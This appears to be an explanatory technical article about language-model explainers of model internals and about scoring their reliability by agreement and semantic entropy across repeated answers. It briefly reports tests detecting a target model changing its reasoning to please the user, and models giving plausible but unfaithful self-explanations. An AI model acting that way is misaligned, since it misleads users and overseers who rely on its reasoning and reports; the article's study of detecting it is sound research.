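# Withholding unreliable interpretability explanations by the consistency and entropy of repeated answers

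## Machine-written explanations and the choice to withhold one

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Early methods for language models checked the internals against a list of concepts that researchers had written in advance. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used a second language model, called the *explainer*, to write its own plain-English description of the internals of the model under study, called the *target model*.

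An explainer nearly always produces a description, and a bad description reads as smoothly as a good one. One remedy is to run the explainer several times on the same question, measure how much the answers agree, and withhold the explanation (called *abstention*) if the answers agree poorly.

### What there is to explain

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an *activation*, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model uses these activations to produce the next token, but they are hard to decode, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for general readers.

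A smaller unit is the *neuron*, a single number in a layer's intermediate calculation. Neurons make poor units of explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, trace this to the way models store concepts as combinations of neurons, which lets a model hold a vast number of them. Sparse autoencoders try to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation h as a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z:

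z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z has its own column in the matrix W_dec, and that column is a direction in activation space. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. The word *feature* can mean either a neuron or one of these directions. One published set of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 directions at each layer, far too many for people to label by hand.

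### Four kinds of explainer

The oldest kind of explainer works from texts. Researchers run the target model over a large corpus, collect the passages on which a feature responds most strongly, and ask the explainer what they have in common. The output is a short phrase such as "legal clauses". In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 in this way to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They then had another model predict, from the label alone, how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text, and correlated the predictions with the real responses. Every neuron got a label, but Feldhus and Kopf report that only 1,000 labels, or about one in three hundred, reached a correlation of 0.8. Some of the low scores may reflect a weak predictor rather than a bad label.

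Other explainers receive the feature's vector itself instead of the passages. The experimenter inserts the vector into the explainer's prompt at a placeholder, in place of a word, and the explainer answers with a phrase saying what the placeholder means. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) notes that without training, a small change in the vector's scale can yield a fluent explanation with no grounding in what the vector encodes. To fix this, the paper introduces an adapter, f(h) = αh + b, which multiplies the vector by a number α and adds a learned vector b before insertion. The vector b is the same for every feature, but it accounts for about 85% of the improvement in validation loss, the prediction error on examples held out of training. Much of what the adapter supplies is therefore general information about what a label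 looks like, which would presumably produce a well-formed label even for a vector that encodes little.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) retrains the later layers of the explainer to turn sparse autoencoder directions into labels. A judge model compared these labels with existing ones from Neuronpedia, a public collection. Agreement ranged from 3.9% for the smallest explainer on a late layer to 80.5% for the largest explainer on an early layer and a favourable set of features. The existing labels are themselves guesses from passages, so a mismatch does not prove an error. But the explainer with 3.9% agreement labelled features just as readily as the one with 80.5%. This may be partly because the training data included only features with a coherent pattern and a specific label, which presumably left no example where the right output was "no clear meaning".

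An *activation oracle* accepts questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models on about a million examples to answer questions about activations from the same base model. The input consists of a layer number, one or more placeholder tokens, and a question in plain English, for instance whether the sentiment of a text is positive. At each placeholder the oracle's own internal vector h receives an addition in the direction of the target's activation v, scaled to the length of h:

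h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle's output is free text. In one test, the target model has learned to hint at a secret word without writing it, and the oracle has to name the word from the activations.

A *natural language autoencoder* takes an activation as input, without a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a text of several paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations. This objective does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The explanations still became more informative during training, but they also contain confabulations, which are specific claims that the activation does not support.

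Karvonen and colleagues write that their activation oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low" because it was not trained to express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word game. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples, depending on the oracle and on how the experimenters obtained the answer. One oracle returned nothing in 14% of its generations, but there is no reason to read an empty output as a deliberate refusal when the oracle was not trained to express uncertainty. The decision to withhold an answer therefore has to be made outside the explainer.

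### Withholding in four steps

The procedure begins by sampling repeated answers to the same question about the same activation. A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. At any temperature above zero, the answers can differ, but sometimes they hardly do. Pepper and colleagues sampled five labels for a vector from a prompt about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", which does not contain the word "backpropagation". All five labels named backpropagation or a close variant, though no two used the same wording.

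Next, a program reduces the samples to a score. The simplest score is the *agreement share*, the fraction of answers that match the most common one. An alternative is entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread. If the score shows enough agreement to meet a threshold, the reader sees the most common answer. Otherwise, the reader sees no explanation. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong explanation would do compared with a missing one.

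Torrielli and colleagues show two samples from a target model that had learned to hide the word "blue". When asked, the oracle reported 100% confidence in both its correct and incorrect answers. Over twenty samples, the correct answer had an agreement share of 75% and the incorrect answer had 10%, so any threshold between those values would have kept the correct answer and withheld the incorrect one.

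This approach assumes that repeated runs will tend towards the same answer when the activation carries strong evidence, and that the explainer will guess and give varied answers when it carries little. But guesses can also be repetitive. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked oracles to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written it, and the oracles gave the same handful of numbers regardless of the problem.

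### Ranking and calibration

Suppose an activation oracle is tested on ten target models, each with its own secret word, and answers the same question twenty times for each model. The invented data below are sorted from the highest agreement share to the lowest. The last column shows a second score, which gives the same order.

| Most common answer | Secret word | Correct | Agreement share | Rescaled score |
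|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | moon | yes | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| gold | gold | yes | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| ship | ship | yes | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| secret | cloud | no | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| leaf | leaf | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| song | dance | no | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| password | wave | no | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| hint | clock | no | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| yes | snow | no | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| word | flame | no | 0.55 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.80 on the agreement share, the reader sees five of the ten explanations. *Coverage*, the fraction of explanations shown, is 0.5. One of the five is wrong, so the *selective risk*, the fraction of shown explanations that are wrong, is 0.2. Precision is one minus the selective risk, here 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.90 lowers the risk to 0 and the coverage to 0.3. Without a threshold, coverage is 1 and risk is 0.6.

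The same trade-off appears in real data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, used an oracle that named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. They drew ten samples per item and kept only the items on which at least 80% of the samples agreed. Coverage fell to 19.4%, and 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, independent of any threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the score ranks answers no better than chance. Four correct and six incorrect answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher share in every pair except "leaf" against "secret", so the AUROC is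 23/24, or about 0.96.

*Calibration* is a different property, the match between a score and how often answers with that score are correct. It is poor here, since the agreement shares average 0.775 but only 40% of the answers are correct. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's average score and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Ten equal-width bins are common, but two are enough for a table this small. The top five answers have an average share of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.10. The bottom five have an average share of 0.65 and an accuracy of zero, a gap of 0.65. The ECE is therefore 0.375.

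The same scores can therefore rank answers very well and still be poorly calibrated. A reader who took the agreement share for a probability might set the threshold at 0.5 to see only explanations that are more likely right than wrong, but would see all ten, six of them wrong. The rescaled score has the same AUROC and an ECE of 0.03, and a threshold of 0.5 on it shows five explanations, four of them correct. Rescaling needs labelled answers, and because the rescaling in this table was fitted to the same answers it scores, it looks better than it would on new ones. A score with a low ECE can also be useless for choosing which explanations to show. For example, a score of 0.40 for every answer would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

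Torrielli and colleagues found the same split on the oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The probability that the oracle assigned to its own answer had an AUROC of 0.840 and an ECE of 0.255. The agreement share over twenty samples at temperature 1.0 ranked the answers about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.829, but its ECE was only 0.057. Bauer and colleagues found a cruder case in yes-or-no questions about whether a target model had changed its reasoning to please the user. The oracle nearly always answered "No" and was right half the time, which is chance. Yet the margin between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.83, so the scores contained a useful signal but the cut-off was in the wrong place.

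An auditor who reads the highest-scoring explanations first and checks each by hand needs only scores that rank the explanations well. The scores must also be calibrated if someone wants to set a threshold in advance and rely on the explanations that pass it being right nine times in ten.

### False, vague and unfaithful explanations

In the secret-word game, an answer is correct if it matches a word that the experimenters know, so no human rater has to judge it. Most explanations have no known answer to compare against. Some are false, as when an explanation from a natural language autoencoder includes a king whom the text never mentions. Others are too vague to check, such as an oracle's report that the target model "is working through a problem." Making explanations more specific can also make false claims easier to detect. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle on new conversational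 data that led it to produce more specific claims, and they attribute an initial rise in measured hallucination to that specificity.

The hardest failure to notice is an explanation that is plausible enough to convince a reader but not *faithful*, meaning true of what the target model computes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, warn that a model's plausible account of its own decision may have no relation to the computation behind it. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's earlier post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), gives an example in which a target model's reasoning mentions modular arithmetic and the model is about to change course. The oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. This may well be true, but the oracle could have rebuilt the nearby words from the activation and guessed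 the rest. Jakkli and colleagues call this shortcut text inversion.

Agreement share catches false answers when they differ from run to run. Vague answers pass easily because generic phrases are easy to repeat, and text inversion passes because the nearby words are the same on every run. Other scores miss different failures. Pepper and colleagues tested feature labels by how well a label picks out texts that activate the feature (its *detection score*) and by how often texts written from the label activate it (its *generation score*). A broad label can do well on detection and badly on generation, while a precise one can do the reverse.

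Filtering is easier in the secret-word game than it would be in an audit. The game counts generic answers such as "secret" or "password" as wrong, and the text near the activations never contains the hidden word, so text inversion can only produce an error. In an audit, someone might ask an oracle why a model changed approach halfway through a proof, and a vague answer or a paraphrase of the last few lines may look like a success.

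## Measuring agreement across repeated answers

To compute an agreement share, a program samples k answers at temperature T and reduces each one to a form it can compare with the others. If a₁, …, a_k are the reduced answers, the share is

c = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = mode(a₁, …, a_k)]

Here mode(a₁, …, a_k) is the most common answer, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they do not.

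Most of the difficulty lies in the reduction. Suppose an explainer labels one sparse autoencoder feature ten times and gives the invented labels below.

| Label | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| apologies | 3 | apology |
| expressions of apology | 1 | apology |
| saying sorry | 1 | apology |
| apologetic phrases | 1 | apology |
| customer service replies | 1 | customer service |
| messages from customer support | 1 | customer service |
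| polite requests | 1 | politeness |
| negative emotions | 1 | emotion |

If only identical wording counts as a match, the most common of the ten labels is "apologies", with a share of 0.3. If labels with the same meaning also match, six of the ten agree and the share is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would withhold the label under the first rule and show it under the second, so readers need to know the matching rule to interpret a share.

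### From chains of reasoning to single words

The formula goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which Wang, Wei and colleagues tried to improve a language model's answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions. For each question, they sampled 40 chains of reasoning at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7. In each chain, the model wrote out intermediate steps before its final answer. They then took a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the steps.

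In one example question, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, produced a chain of reasoning that left out the second stop and gave 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first placing the second stop at mile 45. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, taking the most common answer across sampled chains raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

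Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its reasoning chain, adjusted for the chain's length. This scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains.

Using the share to measure confidence was a by-product. On GSM8K, accuracy was higher on questions where more of the chains agreed, and the paper suggests reading low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. It restricts the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Open-ended text, such as the apology labels, would first need a way to tell whether two answers agree.

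Torrielli and colleagues applied the method to activation oracles, which answered with a single word instead of a chain of reasoning. This removes part of the original argument for trusting agreement. Wang and colleagues had supposed that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, whereas incorrect chains reach different answers. An oracle that names a word immediately produces no such steps. Its twenty answers are draws from one probability distribution, and the share that agree estimates the probability of the oracle's most likely word.

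Voting also does little to improve the oracle's accuracy. The oracle for Qwen3-8B produced the right word 41.4% of the time under greedy decoding and 40.2% of the time when the answer was chosen by a vote over twenty samples at temperature 1.0. At the most favourable temperature, voting reached only 42.4%. For these oracles, repeated sampling provides a measure of confidence but hardly ever produces a better answer.

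### The design of the secret-word study

The secret-word game of Torrielli and colleagues uses twenty common words, such as "moon", "clock" and "salt", with a separate fine-tuned copy of the target model for each word. The experimenters give one of these copies one of 100 prompts, for example "Hint me", and record its activations at a single layer over the last ten tokens of the prompt. The oracle receives those activations and one of three questions, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

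Each combination of word, prompt and question is one sample, so each oracle has 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 samples. Each agreement share is calculated from twenty answers, so each oracle generated 120,000 answers at each temperature. The four oracles explain Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, open models from Alibaba and Google with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Torrielli and colleagues compared the agreement share with four other kinds of confidence score on the same samples.

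The game suits this purpose because its correct answers are known and the oracle gives enough right and wrong answers to compare. Other tests for activation oracles are less suitable. The oracle is almost always right on a test about gender and rarely right on one about invented people, and a third test needs a language model to grade the answers. The game also has a clear baseline, because an oracle without activations would get the same input for all twenty words and could be right at most one time in twenty. All four oracles did better than that.

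Three features of the design make the results look somewhat better than an auditor should expect.

The first concerns the reduction step, in which the program searches each output for the first of the twenty possible secret words and keeps it as the answer. If it finds none, it keeps the output's first word. Torrielli and colleagues class the agreement share as a method that needs no list of possible answers. The oracle isn't given one, but the program that reduces its outputs uses one. An auditor without the list would have to pick out the key word from each output in some other way, and would probably make mistakes that lower the share.

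The choice of layer also depended on known answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret does not have. For three of the four oracles, the experimenters tested the layers on the game itself and chose the most accurate of the three depths used in the oracle's training.

Finally, the 6,000 samples provide much less evidence than 6,000 independent trials would, because the 300 samples for each word share one target model. The oracle for Qwen3-8B found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time, and the oracle for Gemma-2-9B never found "wave" or "song". The mix of words also affects calibration. On Qwen3-8B at temperature 1.0, the ECE of the share rose from 0.057 with all twenty words to 0.213 with only "snow" and "ship", which this oracle found more often than most. An ECE measured on one set of questions can therefore be a poor estimate for an easier or harder set.

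### Why low temperatures inflate agreement

A language model divides its scores for the possible tokens by the temperature, T, before it samples a token. This raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that at temperature 1 an oracle gives "moon" a probability of 0.4, "secret" 0.3, "snow" 0.2 and "word" 0.1. The probability of "moon" rises to 0.67 at temperature 0.3 and falls to 0.33 at temperature 2.

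The temperature doesn't affect whether "moon" is the secret word, but it does change the agreement share. If answers like this one are right 40% of the time, the share is calibrated at temperature 1, too high by 0.27 at temperature 0.3, and too low at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, every sample becomes the greedy answer and the share becomes 1, even if the oracle had little evidence for that answer.

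Torrielli and colleagues measured this effect on all four oracles. They tested temperatures above 1.5 only on the two oracles whose calibration was still improving at 1.5. Each cell below gives the ECE (lower is better), then the AUROC (higher is better).

| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334 / 0.784 | 0.479 / 0.837 | 0.613 / 0.617 | 0.453 / 0.743 |
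| 0.7 | 0.097 / 0.830 | 0.218 / 0.863 | 0.338 / 0.689 | 0.260 / 0.880 |
| 1.0 | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| 1.3 | 0.076 / 0.823 | 0.125 / 0.837 | 0.079 / 0.722 | 0.117 / 0.876 |
| 1.5 | 0.083 / 0.824 | 0.103 / 0.812 | 0.054 / 0.748 | 0.131 / 0.864 |
| 2.0 | – | 0.077 / 0.770 | 0.050 / 0.738 | – |

On Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell only from 41.9% to 40.2% as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, so nearly all of the drop in the ECE came from lower shares.

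The best temperature was 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for Gemma-3-27B, 1.75 for Gemma-2-9B (with an ECE of 0.040) and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. An oracle is calibrated when it repeats an answer as often as that answer is right, and temperature mainly changes how often it repeats itself. An oracle that puts most of its probability on one word but is often wrong needs a high temperature to lower the share of its answers that agree until it matches its accuracy.

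Accuracy alone does not determine the right temperature. The oracles for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B have similar accuracy under greedy decoding, 41% and 43%, but at temperature 1.0 the Gemma oracle's ECE is more than twice the Qwen oracle's. Training scores a model's predictions at temperature 1, which gives some reason to expect good calibration there, but this may not carry over to the game, which is far from anything in the oracles' training data.

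Torrielli and colleagues call a temperature of 1.0 a safe choice for an auditor who has no labelled answers for tuning it. At 1.0, the worst ECE on any of the four oracles is 0.177, lower than the worst ECE of any other kind of score that works on free text. A temperature of 1.3 looks safer by the same test, with a worst ECE of 0.125 and only a slightly lower AUROC. But all four oracles come from one training recipe, and an oracle trained differently might need another temperature.

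Raising the temperature to improve calibration can also worsen the ranking. On Qwen3.6-27B, the temperature with the best ECE, 2.0, had the worst AUROC of the eight tested. The best AUROC, 0.864, came at temperature 0.5, where the ECE was 0.327. Accuracy also fell, from 23.1% at temperature 0.5 to 17.2% at 2.0. Someone who only wants to read the most reliable explanations first should sample this oracle at a low temperature and use the shares only to rank the explanations.

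That advice fails for Gemma-2-9B, where the AUROC at temperature 0.3 is 0.617, not far above chance. If all twenty answers are the same for most questions, right and wrong answers tie at a share of 1 and the score cannot separate them. Torrielli and colleagues tested a more extreme case by drawing ten answers per question with *power sampling*, which makes likely answers likelier by raising the probability of a whole answer, rather than of each token, to a power α. At α = 2 the answers still varied, and their agreement had an AUROC of 0.858 on Qwen3.6-27B. At α = 8 all ten answers usually matched the greedy answer, and the AUROC on the same oracle fell to 0.653.

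### How many samples to draw

An agreement share is an estimate from a finite sample. If the explainer gives its favourite answer with probability p, the share over k independent samples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / k)

For p = 0.8, the standard error is about 0.13 with ten samples and 0.09 with twenty. In the apology example, a share of 0.6 over ten samples has a standard error of about 0.15, so another ten labels could easily produce a share of 0.5 or 0.7. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

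These errors change which explanations a reader sees. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.8, the setting Bauer and colleagues used in their filter, an explanation whose true share is 0.6 still reaches the threshold 17% of the time. With twenty samples, it does so 5% of the time. Adding samples does not help an explanation whose true share is exactly 0.8, which misses the threshold 32% of the time with ten samples and 37% with twenty.

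Small samples also bias the share upwards. The standard error formula assumes the favourite answer is known in advance, but the program picks whichever answer came up most in the sample. If an explainer chooses among ten answers at random, its true share is 0.1. With three samples, the lowest share it can receive is 0.33, and the average is 0.43. With twenty samples, the average is still about 0.2. The bias is largest for pure guesses, which the score is supposed to detect.

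It probably explains much of what Torrielli and colleagues found when they recomputed the shares from only the first few of their twenty answers. The results below are for Qwen3-8B at temperature 1.0.

| Samples | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.5% | 0.240 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 33.4% | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| 10 | 37.1% | 0.069 | 0.835 |
| 20 | 40.2% | 0.057 | 0.829 |

The calibration error fell by more than two thirds between three and ten samples and only slightly after that. The ranking was nearly as good with three samples as with twenty. Accuracy kept rising, but only towards the 41.4% that greedy decoding achieves. At temperature 1.0, a single sample is often a word to which the oracle assigns low probability, and voting among three samples does little to correct this. An alternative that needs little compute would be to show the greedy answer and use the samples only to count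 how many agree with it.

The ranking gained more from extra samples on the other oracles. Going from three samples to twenty raised the AUROC from 0.735 to 0.812 on Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.814 to 0.876 on Gemma-3-27B. Torrielli and colleagues judge that calibration and ranking are mostly in place at ten samples. This seems fair for three of the oracles, but on Gemma-2-9B the ECE still fell from 0.101 at ten samples to 0.054 at twenty. Wang and colleagues also recommend starting with five or ten chains, but to improve accuracy rather than to measure the share of answers that agree.

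The compute required grows in proportion to k. Twenty short answers to one question about one activation take little compute, but ten labels for each of the roughly 131,000 directions in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B would take 1.3 million generations, not counting the work of comparing the labels. Beyond a certain point, extra samples also add little information. They give a more precise estimate of how often the explainer repeats its most common answer, but they don't show whether that answer is correct. If the explainer repeats a wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer's share of a thousand samples will be very close to 0.9.

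### Other meanings of self-consistency

Wang and colleagues called their method self-consistency, and many papers use that name for the agreement share. In research on explanations, the term also refers to two tests that do not count repeated answers.

One test checks whether a model behaves as its explanation implies. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, give the example of a Llama 2 model that rejects a job applicant for a senior software position. The experimenter asks for a minimal edit to the résumé that would change the answer, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The experimenter then submits the edited résumé in a fresh session, so the earlier request cannot influence the outcome. The explanation passes if the model now accepts the applicant.

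Madsen and colleagues also had models list or black out the words that mattered most to a decision. Without those words, the model should no longer be able to make the decision. The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Llama 2 did best with edits, Mistral with lists of words, and Falcon-40B with blacked-out text. This test can contradict the agreement share. A model might name the biology degree in all ten samples, for a share of 1, and still reject the applicant once the degree has changed.

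The other test compares the parts of a prompt that drive a model's answer with the parts that drive its explanation. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) score every token of the prompt by its influence on the probability of the answer, do the same for the explanation, and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that both sets rank the tokens in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. In one multiple-choice question, the words "sails" and "windy" drove the model's answer. An explanation that relied on the same words had a correlation of 0.25, while one that focused on calm seas had 0.08.

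These scores would be little use for withholding wrong answers. Admoni and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers from two Llama models on four sets of questions. The average rank correlation never differed by more than about 0.01 between the two groups, and was sometimes higher for the incorrect answers. The scores also depend heavily on the measure of influence. For each answer, Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations and ranked them with two standard measures, one that hides words from the model and one that uses gradients. The two measures picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, as expected by chance.

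## Measuring entropy across repeated answers

The agreement share depends only on the largest group of matching answers and ignores how the other answers are distributed. Entropy takes every group into account. If the answers fall into groups C with probabilities p(C), their entropy is

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

H is zero when every answer falls into one group, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups or spread more evenly. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Grouping the ten apology labels by meaning gives groups of six, two, one and one, so H = 1.09 nats. Grouping them by exact wording gives eight groups and H = 1.97 nats.

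*Semantic entropy* is entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* for language models that answer factual questions, and most of the evidence for it still comes from question answering.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 0.94 nats. The first two mean the same thing, so they form one group with probability 0.9, and "London" forms another with probability 0.1. The semantic entropy, computed over these two groups, is 0.33 nats.

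To calculate entropy, Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and found that a temperature of 0.5 gave the best ranking of right and wrong answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a later version of the method, with ten answers sampled at temperature 1 and one more at 0.1. It uses the low-temperature answer to judge whether the model was right, and the other ten only to measure the model's uncertainty.

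The program then groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning a reader could infer either from the other. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier trained to detect entailment, and put the question in front of each answer because "Paris" is not a claim on its own. The program takes the answers in turn and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If entailment holds in both directions, the answer joins that group; otherwise it starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the classifier's decisions by hand on each of two sets of questions, and about 93% and 95% were correct.

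Each group then needs a probability. The simplest estimate is a count: if n of the k answers fall into group C, then p(C) = n/k. This works for any explainer, including a commercial model that returns only text. When token probabilities are available, the program can instead add up the probabilities of the answers in each group:

p(C) = Σ p(s) over the answers s in C, with p(s) = Π p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

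Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. The product tends to be smaller for longer answers. If each token has probability 0.8, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8, while a ten-token answer has a probability of only 0.11. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer, then rescale the group probabilities to sum to one. They note that this averaging has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. In their tests, the count version performed about as well as the version with token probabilities.

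The last step applies the formula for H. Many implementations then divide by log k, the largest value that k answers can produce from counts, to get a score between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) does this to make scores comparable across different values of k, but they become only partly comparable. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.67 nats for any number of samples, but the divided score is 0.29 with ten samples and 0.22 with twenty, so a threshold set on ten samples should not be reused on twenty.

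Grouping answers by meaning helped more in tests with full-sentence answers than in a test with short ones. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.9 distinct meanings among ten answers when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for entropy without grouping. Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences, and across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 without grouping. The gap was probably wider because sentences can be paraphrased in more ways, although the models and sampling also differed. Grouping would change little for an activation oracle that answers with one word. It may help more with feature labels, which are also short but which explainers phrase in many ways.

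### What entropy adds to the agreement share

The table below shows both scores for several ways in which ten answers can split.

| Group sizes | Agreement share | Entropy (nats) | Entropy divided by log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.53 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 1.09 | 0.47 |

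In three of the splits, the most common answer has a share of 0.6, but the entropies range from 0.67 to 1.23. Entropy is lowest for the 6/4 split, where the explainer gives a single alternative four times, and highest for the 6/1/1/1/1 split, where it gives four different alternatives once each.

Entropy isn't the better score for every purpose. In the secret-word game, only one answer can be right, and the reader sees the most common one. A 5/5 split has lower entropy than a 6/1/1/1/1 split, so it looks more certain. But if the shares are well calibrated, the answer shown is right 50% of the time in the 5/5 split and 60% of the time in the 6/1/1/1/1 split. The most common answer's share is therefore closer to what the reader wants to know here. It is also on the scale of a probability, whereas converting entropy into a chance of being correct requires fitting the conversion on labelled answers.

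Like the agreement share, entropy from counts makes guesses look too certain when samples are small. An explainer that picks at random among ten meanings has a true entropy of 2.30 nats, but ten samples will usually repeat some meanings and miss others, so the measured entropy averages about 1.77 nats. Low entropy also doesn't show that an answer is correct, because an explainer that always repeats one wrong answer has an entropy of zero.

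### How the grouping rule decides the result

Suppose an explainer labels a feature "boats" four times, "sailing ships" three times and "nautical words" three times. These labels are related but, unlike most of the apology labels, they aren't paraphrases of each other, so they can be grouped in more ways.

| Rule for a match | Group sizes | Agreement share | Entropy divided by log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
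| Each label implies the other | 4, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| One label is a kind of the other | 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| Same broad topic | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

Strict grouping can inflate entropy by separating answers whose differences don't matter to the reader. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. The program grouped the year and the full date separately and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the dates did not conflict.

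Loose grouping has the opposite problem, because the same-topic rule would treat labels as in perfect agreement even when they make different predictions. The labels "boats", "sailing ships" and "nautical words" share a topic, but a text about kayaks should activate a feature for boats and not one for sailing ships, and a text about tides and knots fits only "nautical words". These differences matter to someone who uses the label to predict when the feature will activate, though not to someone who only wants a rough topic.

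Entailment is also harder to define for labels than for answers to questions, because a label has to become a sentence first, and the choice of sentence can reverse the direction of entailment. For example, "Every text about boats activates this feature" implies the same claim about sailing ships, while "Every text that activates this feature is about sailing ships" implies the same claim about boats. Checking only one direction can therefore give opposite results depending on the sentence. Checking both directions treats "boats" and "sailing ships" as different labels with either sentence.

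The order of the answers can matter too. Suppose a lenient judge accepts "boats" as a match for both of the other labels, but does not match "sailing ships" with "nautical words". If "boats" comes first, all ten labels join its group and the entropy is zero. If "sailing ships" comes first, "nautical words" starts a separate group, and the labels may split into groups of 7 and 3, depending on when "boats" appears. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but saw no noticeable effect on answers to factual questions. Feature labels may be more vulnerable, because they often include broad and narrow versions of the same idea.

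High temperatures make grouping less reliable. When Kuhn and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.5, many were nonsensical combinations of words from the prompt, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 decisions. The high temperatures that suited most of the one-word activation oracles could therefore be a poor choice for an explainer that writes phrases or sentences.

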